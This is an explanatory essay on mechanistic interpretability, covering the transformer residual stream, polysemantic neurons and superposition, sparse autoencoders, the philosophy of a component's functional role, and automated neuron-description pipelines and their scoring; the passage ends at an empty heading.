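# Describing what the parts of a neural network do from their activations and downstream effects

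## Background: components, activations and the residual stream

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the numbers inside a trained neural network to learn how it arrives at its outputs. Engineers choose the network's architecture and training procedure, and an optimisation algorithm then adjusts millions or billions of weights until the network does its task well. Nobody decides what each weight is for, so researchers try to take the network apart to find out what it has learned. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide this work into three steps: decompose the network into components, describe what each component does, and validate the descriptions. A statement such as "this neuron detects French text" belongs to the second step, and it remains a hypothesis until someone has tested it.

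Auditors want descriptions of what a model's components do to look inside the model for signs of dangerous behaviour that its answers might not show. Engineers want them for debugging and for steering, which means raising or lowering a component's activation (the number that measures how strongly it responds) to change what the model writes.

### From text to next-token scores

Most of this research now concerns the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A learned table, the embedding, maps each token to a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The model then keeps one running vector for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running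 vector the residual stream and builds its account of transformers around it.

Every layer computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back in. Since layers only ever add, whatever an early layer puts into the vector stays there unless a later layer happens to add its negative. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block consists of several attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another. The other block is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a bank of neurons, often thousands of them, that transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the layers out one after another and arrive at a plain sum. If x_0 is the embedding of a token, the vector at the end of the model is

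x_final = x_0 + (all attention outputs) + (all MLP outputs)

A last matrix, the unembedding, turns this vector into a prediction. It holds one vector u_t for every token t in the vocabulary, and the score of that token, its logit, is a dot product:

logit_t = u_t · x_final

A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when the vectors are long and point the same way. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Because x_final is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with a separate term for each vector that a component added. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) starts from this decomposition, without which it would make little sense to ask what a single component contributes.

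If all of a model's layers were removed, the embedding would go straight to the unembedding. The model could then guess the next token only from the current one, so anything that depends on earlier words has to come from the layers. Elhage and colleagues point out that this direct path still exists in full-sized models, where it seems to hold leftover facts about word pairs, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

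The sum must also account for normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size before each block and before the unembedding. Most of this step can be folded into the neighbouring weights, leaving a single scaling factor. For any one input, this factor multiplies every component's term equally, so their proportions stay the same. But the factor varies between inputs, so adding the same vector to the residual stream can change the logits by different amounts in different texts.

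Attention heads have a structure of their own. What a head adds at position i is

output_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

where x_j is the residual stream at position j. The attention weights A_ij determine which positions the head draws on, and the head computes them by comparing a "query" vector from position i with a "key" vector from each position j. The matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head extracts there and what it adds at position i. These are separate questions, and a description of a head may answer one without the other. A head works through a small subspace of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, and no single number serves as its activation. Researchers look at its attention weights and its output vector instead.

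### The neuron as a pair of vectors

An MLP neuron is easier to write down. In the simplest version, leaving out a constant bias term, it has a reading vector w_in and a writing vector w_out, each as long as the residual stream x, and it does this:

a = f(w_in · x)

contribution = a · w_out

The function f is typically ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or something similar. The number a is the neuron's activation. A neuron "reads" from the residual stream by taking a dot product with it, and "writes" to the stream by adding a multiple of a fixed vector. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, mention a neuron that goes from "Ireland" to "Dublin". Its reading vector would lie along a direction that represents Ireland and its writing vector along one that represents Dublin, so the neuron would add some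 of the Dublin direction whenever the Ireland direction was present in the stream. They treat such talk of concepts as an aid to intuition, and a neuron has both vectors even if nobody has a name for their directions.

The formula does not tie w_out to w_in. Training sets both, and they may be nearly parallel, opposed or unrelated. We can therefore know exactly when a neuron activates without knowing what it adds to the residual stream.

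Many current models, including Llama and OLMo, use gated neurons, which have two reading vectors:

a = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

Swish is a smoothed relative of ReLU. The second factor can be negative, so the same neuron can add its writing vector to the residual stream in one context and subtract it in another. "Strongly active" is therefore ambiguous, because the activation could be strongly positive or strongly negative.

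### Why single neurons resist description

Neurons look like the natural unit because the function f acts on each of them separately, which sets their axes apart from all other directions in the MLP's hidden layer. The residual stream has no special axes. If we rotated it, and adjusted every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave identically, so there is no reason to expect the 300th entry of a residual-stream vector to stand for anything.

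A neuron can have its own axis and still respond to several unrelated things. In the vision model Inception v1, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and most neurons in language models seem to be like this.

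The best-known explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features (loosely, properties of the input) than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can use these extra directions if it tolerates some overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in small networks trained to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five and arranged them in a pentagon.

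In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along each neighbour's direction. Its overlap with the two far directions is negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero. The positive overlap still interferes, but only slightly when two features rarely occur together, so superposition helps only when features are sparse.

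Large models are under strong pressure to represent more features than the residual stream has dimensions. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* calculates that 100 neurons per dimension have written to the stream by layer 25 of a 50-layer model. If features do outnumber dimensions, each neuron's axis overlaps with several feature directions, and the neuron responds to all of those features.

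Superposition is still a hypothesis in real language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons can also arise without it. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example of one on-off neuron and four equally likely features that never occur together, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two of the features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favors the neuron that responds to two features. Whatever the cause in a given model, a one-phrase label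 for a neuron will often be incomplete.

### Sparse autoencoders

If meaningful directions exist but do not line up with neurons, one can try to learn them from data. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give its equations in their standard form. For an activation vector x, taken for example from the residual stream,

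f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder, in the first line, produces a long list of numbers, one for each SAE feature; σ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which sets many of them to zero. The decoder, in the second line, rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum of the columns of W_dec. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i |f_i(x)|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity, so training pushes the SAE to reconstruct each vector from few features. Counting the active features would penalise activity more directly than summing their activations, but a count gives gradient descent no useful gradient. An SAE could also reduce the sum without using fewer features, by shrinking all its activations and lengthening the decoder columns to compensate, so researchers usually fix the columns at length one. Newer variants control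 the number of active features by other means. One keeps only the k largest activations, while JumpReLU, which He and colleagues use, learns a separate threshold for each feature. Their SAEs for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model have roughly 16,000 or 65,000 features, with a target of 80 or 160 active at a time.

An SAE feature has the same form as a simple neuron. Its row of W_enc acts as a reading vector, its column of W_dec acts as a writing vector, and f_i(x) is its activation. But the original model never computes f_i(x), so the feature is part of a reconstruction of the model's activations. If the SAE was trained on MLP neurons, the columns of W_dec are patterns over neurons, and one has to multiply them by the MLP's output weights to get directions in the residual stream.

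The features an SAE finds can be very easy to interpret. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on 8 billion activation samples from an MLP layer with 512 neurons, and focused on an SAE with 4,096 features. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* announcement lists separate features for DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and nutrition statements. Nobody could have found most of these by inspecting neurons one at a time.

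SAE features do not fully capture the model. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers ran GPT-4 on the reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features, its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features also depend on the text used to train the SAE. SAEs trained on general pretraining text tend to lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts have one. The method also assumes that features are directions, and researchers have found several counterexamples. An SAE feature is best treated as a proposal for how to divide the network into parts, which further work may revise.

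### From components to descriptions

He et al. illustrate all three steps. They used SAEs for the decomposition. To find features connected with refusal, they recorded which features were active, how often and how strongly, while a Qwen3 model processed a refusal to help with hacking. This gave them candidate features and an implied description, that these features have to do with refusing. They then tested the description by intervening on selected features during new runs and checking whether the model refused harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Some features pushed the model towards refusal. The check was crude, since it counted any answer containing a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, but without it they would have known only that the features were active during a refusal.

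People often skip that last step. Sharkey and colleagues write that mistaking hypotheses for conclusions has been "regrettably" common in the field. They describe the three steps as a cycle, in which a failed test means that either the description is wrong or the network was divided into the wrong parts.

Some researchers try to avoid the cutting problem by training networks that are readable by design, an approach they call "intrinsic" interpretability. The term is confusing because others use it for any method that examines a model's internals instead of its inputs and outputs. An SAE applied to a finished model is intrinsic in this second sense. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for readable design and places SAEs in the opposite category, "post-hoc" methods, together with interventions on trained models.

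There are three kinds of evidence about a component of an existing network. Recorded activations show which inputs the component responds to, and collecting them only requires running the model on a lot of text. Weights show what the component is built to read and write, and inspecting them doesn't require running the model. Interventions change an internal value during a run, for instance by setting the component's contribution to zero, and show how this affects the rest of the computation. They usually require a new run for each change, which takes a lot of compute when a model has millions of SAE features to test.

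## What counts as a component's role

We can't compare evidence from recorded activations, weights and interventions until we know what a description of a component should get right. A component's functional role is what makes it activate and what its activation changes in later layers and in the output. Sharkey and colleagues accept descriptions that give only one of these but prefer those that give both. For a simple neuron, what makes it activate is described by a function from inputs to the activation a. The effects of the activation also vary with the input, because the same value of a can have different effects depending on what else the residual stream contains and which later components read the neuron's output.

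People often report a component's selectivity, encoded information or importance instead of its role. Selectivity is how strongly and exclusively the component responds to some kind of input, such as French text. Encoded information is whatever an observer could work out from the component's activation. Importance is how much worse the network performs without the component. These measures appeal to researchers partly because each can be computed automatically for thousands of components.

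### The shape-from-shading network

Neuroscientists encountered the difference between a cell's selectivity and its role decades ago. They usually describe a cell in the visual system by its receptive field, the pattern of light to which it responds. Cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright strip or a boundary at a certain angle became known as "bar" or "edge" detectors. *Network model of shape-from-shading* (Lehky and Sejnowski, 1988) gave a reason to distrust such names.

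Their network, which they described at greater length in 1990, had 122 input units, 27 hidden units and 24 output units. They showed it images of simple curved surfaces, on which brightness changes gradually, and a learning algorithm adjusted the connections until the output units gave the surface's curvature. The hidden units developed receptive fields surprisingly similar to those of the cortical cells. An experimenter who recorded from one of these units would have classified it as a bar or edge detector. That would have described its responses correctly, but the network's function was to measure curvature, and nobody had previously associated such receptive fields with shading.

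To find out what the hidden units did, Lehky and Sejnowski also examined each unit's connections to the next stage, which they called its "projective field". From these connections, they found that some hidden units helped to signal the orientation of the curvature, while others helped to separate convex surfaces from concave ones. These projective fields were easy to interpret because the hidden units connected directly to output units whose meanings the experimenters had chosen. A neuron in the middle of a language model writes to a residual stream that dozens of later layers may read, so its projective field includes everything those layers do with its output.

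Real neurons can have receptive and projective fields of very different sizes. *The Projective Field of a Retinal Amacrine Cell* describes an interneuron in the salamander retina that responds to dimming in a small area. Its output covers a much larger area and affects nearly every ganglion cell within reach of its dendrites. Ganglion cells carry the retina's signals to the brain, so the interneuron influences far more of the retina's output than you would expect from its receptive field.

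### Encoded and used information

To find out what information activations contain, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from them. If the probe succeeds, the property is encoded, but the network may not use it. As *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) mentions, experimenters can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of this activity predicts how people categorise the object. On trials where a language model chose the wrong answer from a set of candidates, a probe on its final layer still recovered the right answer 74 per cent of the time, about 37 times the chance rate (*Attention Deficits in Language Models*, 2026).

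Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what can be decoded from a model's activations and what affects its output. They trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, to count black shapes on a grid. The model gives its answer from an extra position called the CLS token. They trained probes to predict the count from each layer's activations, and copied activations from one image's run into another's to see whether the answer changed.

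In the final layers, a probe could read the count from a patch containing a shape with over 90 per cent accuracy, yet copying the patch's activation had no effect on the answer, partly because whatever has not reached the CLS token by the end cannot affect the answer. More surprisingly, copying patch activations in the middle layers could change the answer, even though probes did much worse there. A low probe score therefore did not mean that the activation had little influence. Huang and Chang took a shape that appeared in both a two-shape image and a one-shape image, and copied its middle-layer activation from the first run into the second. The model then answered "two", although the second image contained only one shape. With three or four shapes, copying moved the answer towards the other image's count but often fell short of it.

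A probe can also rely on features that matter little to the model's answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that distinguishes true from false statements using the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a language model. They ranked SAE features in two ways: by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction, and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, although chance would give fewer than one. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer for 13 to 27 per cent of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed it for 6 per cent, and removing random features changed it for 1 per cent.

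Some of this gap arises because Tiwari and colleagues ranked the probe's features without considering how strongly each one activates. When they took activation into account, removing the features they selected changed 17.6 per cent of answers. The probe was a better guide to which features the model uses than its weights alone suggested, but they needed interventions to find that out.

Some philosophers define representation partly by use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines a representation as an internal component whose function is to encode information about something external and so drive appropriate behaviour. Under this definition, a network does not represent information that a probe can find but nothing downstream uses. The definition depends on what "function" means, which philosophers have long disputed.

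### Two accounts of function

The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but we would call only pumping its function. *Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) traces the difference to what we are trying to explain. We can often explain a complicated capacity of a system by breaking it down into simpler capacities of its parts and showing how they work together. A worker on an assembly line can do many things, but the worker's function on the line is the task we cite when we explain how the line makes its product.

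Cummins says that the function of x in a system s is to φ, relative to an analysis A of s's capacity to ψ, if x can φ in s and A adequately explains how s can ψ, partly in terms of x's ability to φ. The heart is a pump relative to an analysis of circulation. It would also be a noise-maker relative to an analysis of a person's psychology if its regular thumps helped to explain something in that psychology.

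By this account, we can't say what a neuron does in a trained network until we say which of the network's capacities we want to explain. The neuron could have one role in translation and a different role, or none, in arithmetic. The account also makes it less worrying that SAEs of different sizes divide the same model into different features. Williams and colleagues see no reason to assume that a network has one true decomposition, and would judge each decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

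Cummins finds a functional analysis more interesting when the parts' capacities are simpler than the whole's and different in kind, because the way the parts are organised then explains more. Saying that a model has a French-writing neuron, for example, would be a poor explanation of how it writes French.

The rival account defines function by history. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* describes, a trait's function consists of the effects that contributed in the past to the selection of organisms with the trait. *A generalized selected effects theory of function* (Garson, 2016) also counts activity that contributed to the bearer's being retained over others in a population, even if it did not help the bearer reproduce. Training resembles such a process because it keeps changes that reduce the loss, but Garson's account requires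 a population, and gradient descent usually adjusts a single set of weights.

Cummins argued that natural selection doesn't let us explain why an organism has a part by citing what the part does, because mutations arise regardless of their usefulness and selection can only remove the genetic plans that turn out badly. Whether or not he was right about biology, his argument doesn't apply to gradient descent, which calculates each change to a weight from that weight's effect on the loss. A neuron therefore has its weights partly because of what it did during training.

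The two accounts can assign different functions to the same component. Cummins discusses the contractile vacuole, a structure that expels excess water from freshwater protozoans. Marine protozoans also have one, although they tend to lose water rather than gain it. Similarly, fine-tuning might change a model's later layers so that they use an old neuron for something new. The neuron would immediately have a new function on Cummins's account, but on the selection account it would keep its old one, at least until training had preserved the neuron for its new effect. We can identify Cummins's kind of function by studying the finished network, but to identify a selected function we need to know how the network was trained.

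Millikan (2002), in *Biofunctions*, considers it pointless to argue over which analysis of function is correct and explores both as useful to biology, although Millikan's own theory of "proper functions" belongs to the historical tradition. Cummins's analysis is usually more practical for describing components, since researchers have the finished weights and want to know how the model works now. Functional role is broader than either notion because it includes all of a component's downstream effects, even incidental ones analogous to heart sounds. A useful description has to pick out the effects that help explain something the model can do.

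### Role and importance

Cummins uses the kidneys to show that a part can have a function without being necessary. The left kidney removes waste from the blood, but a person with a healthy right kidney can live without it. If only necessary parts had functions, neither kidney in a healthy person would have a function.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports a similar case in a language model. One unit distinguished function words, such as "the", from content words. Removing its output changed the next-token loss by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount, because many other units carried the same distinction. Removing the corresponding direction from the whole layer's output increased the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of equal size. Testing the units one by one would have made the distinction seem unimportant.

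A large effect can also be misleading. Hu and colleagues point to experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a brain region disrupted the birds' singing, but birds whose region was permanently damaged soon recovered their song. The sudden silencing had disturbed circuits downstream, so the immediate loss of song was not a good measure of what the region contributed. Even when a component is necessary, its necessity does not tell us what it does.

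Selectivity also does not reliably predict importance. Hu and colleagues cite studies of vision networks in which a unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much the task depended on that unit, though others have found units with clear meanings that did change the network's behaviour when manipulated.

### Why a response profile does not fix a role

A component's response profile is its activation on every possible input. The argument that a complete response profile would still leave the role open has four premises:

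1. A component's role includes what its activation changes downstream.
2. These changes depend on its writing weights and on the later components that read what it writes.
3. Its response profile depends only on its reading weights and on the computation that comes before it.
4. The writing weights and later components can differ while everything that determines the response profile stays the same.

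So two components can have the same response profile but different roles. Both accounts define function by effects, which supports the first premise, though someone could reject that premise and use "role" to mean selectivity. The other premises follow from the order of computation in a transformer and the independence of its weights.

We can check the argument with two copies of a language model that differ in a single neuron. The neuron has the same reading vector in both copies, but its writing vector is w in one and −w in the other. If both copies process the same text, the neuron receives the same input and has the same activation at every token. The same texts will activate it most, and any probe trained on its activation will give the same result.

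Suppose that the neuron responds to mentions of Ireland, that its activation is 4, and that w has a dot product of 0.5 with the unembedding vector for "Dublin". Ignoring normalisation and later layers, the neuron adds 2 to the logit of "Dublin" in one copy and subtracts 2 in the other. Relative to a token whose logit the neuron doesn't change, this multiplies the odds of "Dublin" by e², or about 7.4, in the first copy and divides them by the same factor in the second. Recording the neuron's activations would not reveal this difference, however many were recorded, but in this simple case inspecting the writing vectors would. A formal non-identification result, discussed later, makes the limit on what activations can reveal precise.

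Defenders of activation descriptions can object that training does not choose writing vectors at random. If nothing downstream used a neuron's output, changing its activation would not change the loss, so the gradient for its reading vector would be zero. Training would not tend to develop or preserve a precise detector under those conditions. So if a neuron responds cleanly to French text, the model probably uses it for something to do with French.

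This is a good reason to treat activations as a clue to a component's role, but it doesn't tell us what the component is used for. The hidden units in the shape-from-shading network were useful, but calling them edge detectors would have missed their role. Training can also produce by-products. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models that needed a linguistic property for their task, such as tense or subject number, with models that did not. When the models learned their word embeddings from scratch, probes recovered the property about equally well from both. This evidence concerns whole representations, so it doesn't show that training creates precise single-neuron detectors for no purpose. But a neuron that training shaped to detect legal language might also respond to Latin, even if that response has no use.

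Other components are useful because they suppress an output. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui et al., 2026) combines receptive and projective fields to measure what units contribute in ResNet-50, an image classifier, and finds that a highly active unit can count against the network's answer. The activations cannot show this, because ReLU makes them zero or positive whether the unit raises or lowers the output. If the same happens in a language model, a neuron that responds strongly to French text could serve to make the next word less likely to be French.

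## Describing what makes a component activate

Researchers first have to find out that a neuron responds to French, whether it promotes French or suppresses it. To do this, they can look for texts that strongly activate the neuron, work out which parts of an input are responsible for an activation, or construct an input that activates the neuron as strongly as possible. These methods only require choosing or altering the input, not changing anything inside the model.

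### Strongly activating examples

In the most common method, researchers run the model on a large set of text excerpts and record the component's activation at every token. They then rank the excerpts by the highest activation in each and read the top ten or twenty to see what they have in common.

The text searched for activating examples has to include the kinds of input that the component responds to. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model first trained on web text, so they searched both a million chat conversations and 10 billion tokens of web pages. Llama's neurons are gated and can have negative activations, so the researchers collected two sets of examples per neuron, one for the most positive activations and one for the most negative. One neuron's most positive activations came from passages that mentioned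 the eastern Sierra or the East Coast. Looking only at those would have missed its most negative activations, which came from passages about places such as Portland and Puget Sound.

People and language models can describe the same component differently. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing components, has four descriptions of one neuron in GPT-2 small. GPT-4 Turbo described it as responding to numbers in sports scores and statistics. Users described it as responding to a number smaller than the one before it, to phrases that state what something is, or to a mixture of sports scores, team names and the words "is a". Lists of text that activates a component can also mislead, since a different body of text may suggest a different meaning for the same component.

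### Attributing an activation to the input

A list of examples shows where a component was active but not which words caused the activation. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, discusses an SAE feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A reader who sees only excerpts with "stop" highlighted could easily overlook the negation.

Attribution methods assign each part of the input a share of the activation. The simplest way is to change one part and run the model again. Suppose the feature's activation on "stop" is 8 in "We won't stop now" and 0 in "We will stop now". The feature evidently depends on "won't". This takes a new run for every change, so many researchers use gradients instead. A single backward pass gives the sensitivity of the activation a to every input embedding e_i, and the share of token i is approximately

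share_i ≈ (e_i − e_i′) · ∂a/∂e_i

where e_i′ is a neutral embedding for comparison.

A gradient estimate of a cue's effect assumes that the activation changes in a straight line as the cue is removed, which may not be true. For example, a neuron that needs only one of two cues might have activation a = min(1, c₁ + c₂). If both cues are fully present (c₁ = c₂ = 1), removing either one leaves the activation at 1, and the gradient for each is zero. Both methods therefore give the cues no credit, even though the activation would be 0 if both were removed. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from an input with no cues to the actual input. Here the gradient for each cue is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest, so each cue gets a share of 0.5, and the shares add up to the full activation.

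Sharkey and colleagues still regard accurate and efficient attribution as an open problem. Some gradient-based methods have produced attributions that depended on neither the model nor the data and so can't have explained much about the model. Perturbation has a different weakness, since deleting words can leave a fragment unlike anything in the training data, and the model may then behave unusually.

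### Synthesising an input

Gradients can also guide the construction of a new input. For a vision network, researchers start with an image of random noise, calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the component's activation, adjust the pixels to increase it, and repeat. They search for the image x that maximises

a(x) − λR(x)

where R penalises unnatural images, for instance those in which neighbouring pixels differ a lot. Others confine the search to images that a generative model can produce. Synthesis can separate causes that occur together in real data. If every photograph that activates a unit shows a dog on grass, the synthesised image should contain grass only if grass increases the activation. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence, however, that natural examples may help people more, and that synthesis struggles to uncover trojans, which are hidden triggers that someone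 has planted in a network.

Text is harder to synthesise this way because there is nothing halfway between one token and the next. A practical substitute is to have a language model write texts that fit a proposed description and check whether they activate the component. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe a method of this kind called SASC, which works on anything that turns text into a number, including a small region of a brain scan. It summarises the short phrases that produce the highest values, generates new text from the summary, and calculates

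score = (average on matching text − average on unrelated text) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the component's activation. On artificial components with known descriptions, SASC found the right one 88 per cent of the time, and about 67 per cent when its developers added noise or restricted the available text. Atkinson and Feucht suspect that these figures are somewhat high, because the phrases came from the same dataset as the known descriptions.

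### Explaining neurons with GPT-4

Reading examples by hand takes minutes per component, and a model may have hundreds of thousands of neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the work at OpenAI. Using GPT-4, they described all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 48 layers. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, lay out the procedure, which they went on to modify:

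1. Run GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each and record every neuron's activations.
2. For each neuron, give GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, as a list of tokens and numbers, and ask for a short description.
3. Give the description and some new excerpts, without the activations, to a simulator (also GPT-4), which predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

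The predictions are on a scale from 0 to 10. The simulator assigns a probability to each whole number, and the prediction is the average of the numbers weighted by their probabilities. If it gives 8 a probability of 0.75 and 4 a probability of 0.25, the prediction is 7.

To see how the score works, suppose the explainer describes the "stop" feature simply as "the word 'stop'", and we test this on two short excerpts:

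| Token | We | won't | stop | now | The | bus | stop | closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

With a_i for the actual activations, s_i for the simulated ones and bars for averages, the correlation is

r = Σ(s_i − s̄)(a_i − ā) / √(Σ(s_i − s̄)² × Σ(a_i − ā)²)

The simulated activations average 2 and the actual ones average 1, so r = 48 / √(96 × 56), or about 0.65. Without the second excerpt, r would be 1, and the description would look perfect.

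A description can also be too narrow. If we replace the second excerpt with "Please don't stop here", where the actual activation is also 8, and change the description to "'stop' after 'won't'", the simulator misses one of the two real activations and r is again 0.65. We therefore can't tell from the score alone whether a description is too broad or too narrow. We also can't tell whether the predictions are the right size, since halving all of them would leave r unchanged.

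Most of the descriptions scored badly. Choi and colleagues report an average score of 0.151 and note that the most common scores in most layers were close to zero. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and most of these neurons were "not very interesting". Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 best-scoring neurons were mostly in early layers. The method also did worse on larger models.

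A low score may mean that GPT-4 missed the pattern or that no short description fits the neuron. Bills and colleagues searched layer 10 for directions that were easier to describe. They started from random directions and alternated between describing a direction and adjusting it so that its activations better matched the simulator's predictions. Atkinson and Feucht report that the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. So the explainer and simulator worked when there was something simple to describe, and much of the difficulty probably came from using neurons as the units. But the search selected directions for being describable, and the model may make no particular use of them.

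The descriptions of the neurons themselves could also be improved. Scores rose when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing the neuron's activations on them. Even so, humans wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did at the time.

Bills and colleagues had a more demanding test as well, which they called ablation scoring. They replaced a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones during a run and measured how far the model's predictions moved. The score is

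1 − D_simulated / D_mean

where D_simulated is the average change in the model's predictions when it uses the simulated activations, and D_mean is the change when the neuron's activation stays fixed at its average. A score of 1 means that the substitution made no difference, and 0 means that the simulated activations were no better than a constant. Because this was expensive, they mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

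Ablation scoring gives more weight to errors that matter to the output, but it doesn't test whether the description mentions the neuron's effect. If the simulated activations are accurate, the neuron's own writing vector reproduces that effect even when the description leaves it out. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences, and "activates on full stops" would describe its activations equally well in both cases. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even in the most confident descriptions, so many of them were unreliable about activations too.

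### Cheaper scoring and wider samples

Barez and colleagues call the sequence of extracting features, explaining them and simulating their activations the "classical" pipeline. Later researchers have mostly kept its outline and replaced individual parts. Lee and colleagues changed only the format of the examples. They gave the explainer ordinary text followed by a list of the most active tokens, instead of text with an activation after every token. This made the prompt 2.4 times shorter. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average score for randomly chosen neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125, but with GPT-4 the format made no significant difference.

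EleutherAI made larger changes in 2024, when it applied the method to SAE features. Its researchers found that descriptions of GPT-2 features based only on the strongest activations were too narrow, and that descriptions based on examples from the whole range of activations did better. They also replaced simulation with two easier tasks. In "detection", a language model receives a description and several texts and decides which texts activate the feature. The researchers take five activating texts from each tenth of the activation range and 20 random texts that don't activate the feature. In "fuzzing", they highlight some tokens in each text, and the model judges whether these are the tokens that activate the feature.

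The average of the detection and fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores. At July 2024 prices, scoring a million features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have cost about $96,000 by simulation and $2,540 by detection or fuzzing.

Detection does little to expose descriptions that are too broad. Random text rarely contains the word "stop", so a model using the description "the word 'stop'" would correctly reject nearly all the inactive texts, even if that description were too broad. EleutherAI acknowledges that random texts are weak counterexamples. Fuzzing should have helped, but the scoring model failed to recognise wrongly highlighted texts. In a separate test, the researchers asked a model to write texts that matched each description. For a significant fraction of descriptions, these texts did not activate the feature, either because the description lacked some necessary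 context or because the model was poor at following it.

### Trained explainers

Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce improved the explainer by having it write many candidate descriptions for each neuron. For one neuron, a candidate about technical information and official documentation scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. They generated 50 candidates for each of 2,000 neurons, kept the best according to a simulator they had trained, and trained GPT-4o-mini to write descriptions like those. The trained explainer then wrote 25 candidates for each set of examples from all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

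On 100 random neurons, these machine-written descriptions scored 0.61 on average, against 0.55 for those by a human expert who spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron. Because the simulator was trained on machine-written descriptions, it might have been biased towards them, so Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with an ordinary Llama model as the simulator. The machine-written descriptions still scored higher, at 0.38 against 0.34, but both scores were much lower than before.

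We should be careful about comparing 0.61 with the earlier average of 0.151 for GPT-2 XL, because the two projects used different simulators, texts and models. Choi and colleagues also scored descriptions mainly on the strongest activations, with 20 top excerpts for every 5 random ones. They mention that some behaviour they wanted to understand depended on weaker activations, which their descriptions might not cover.

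### Several descriptions for one neuron

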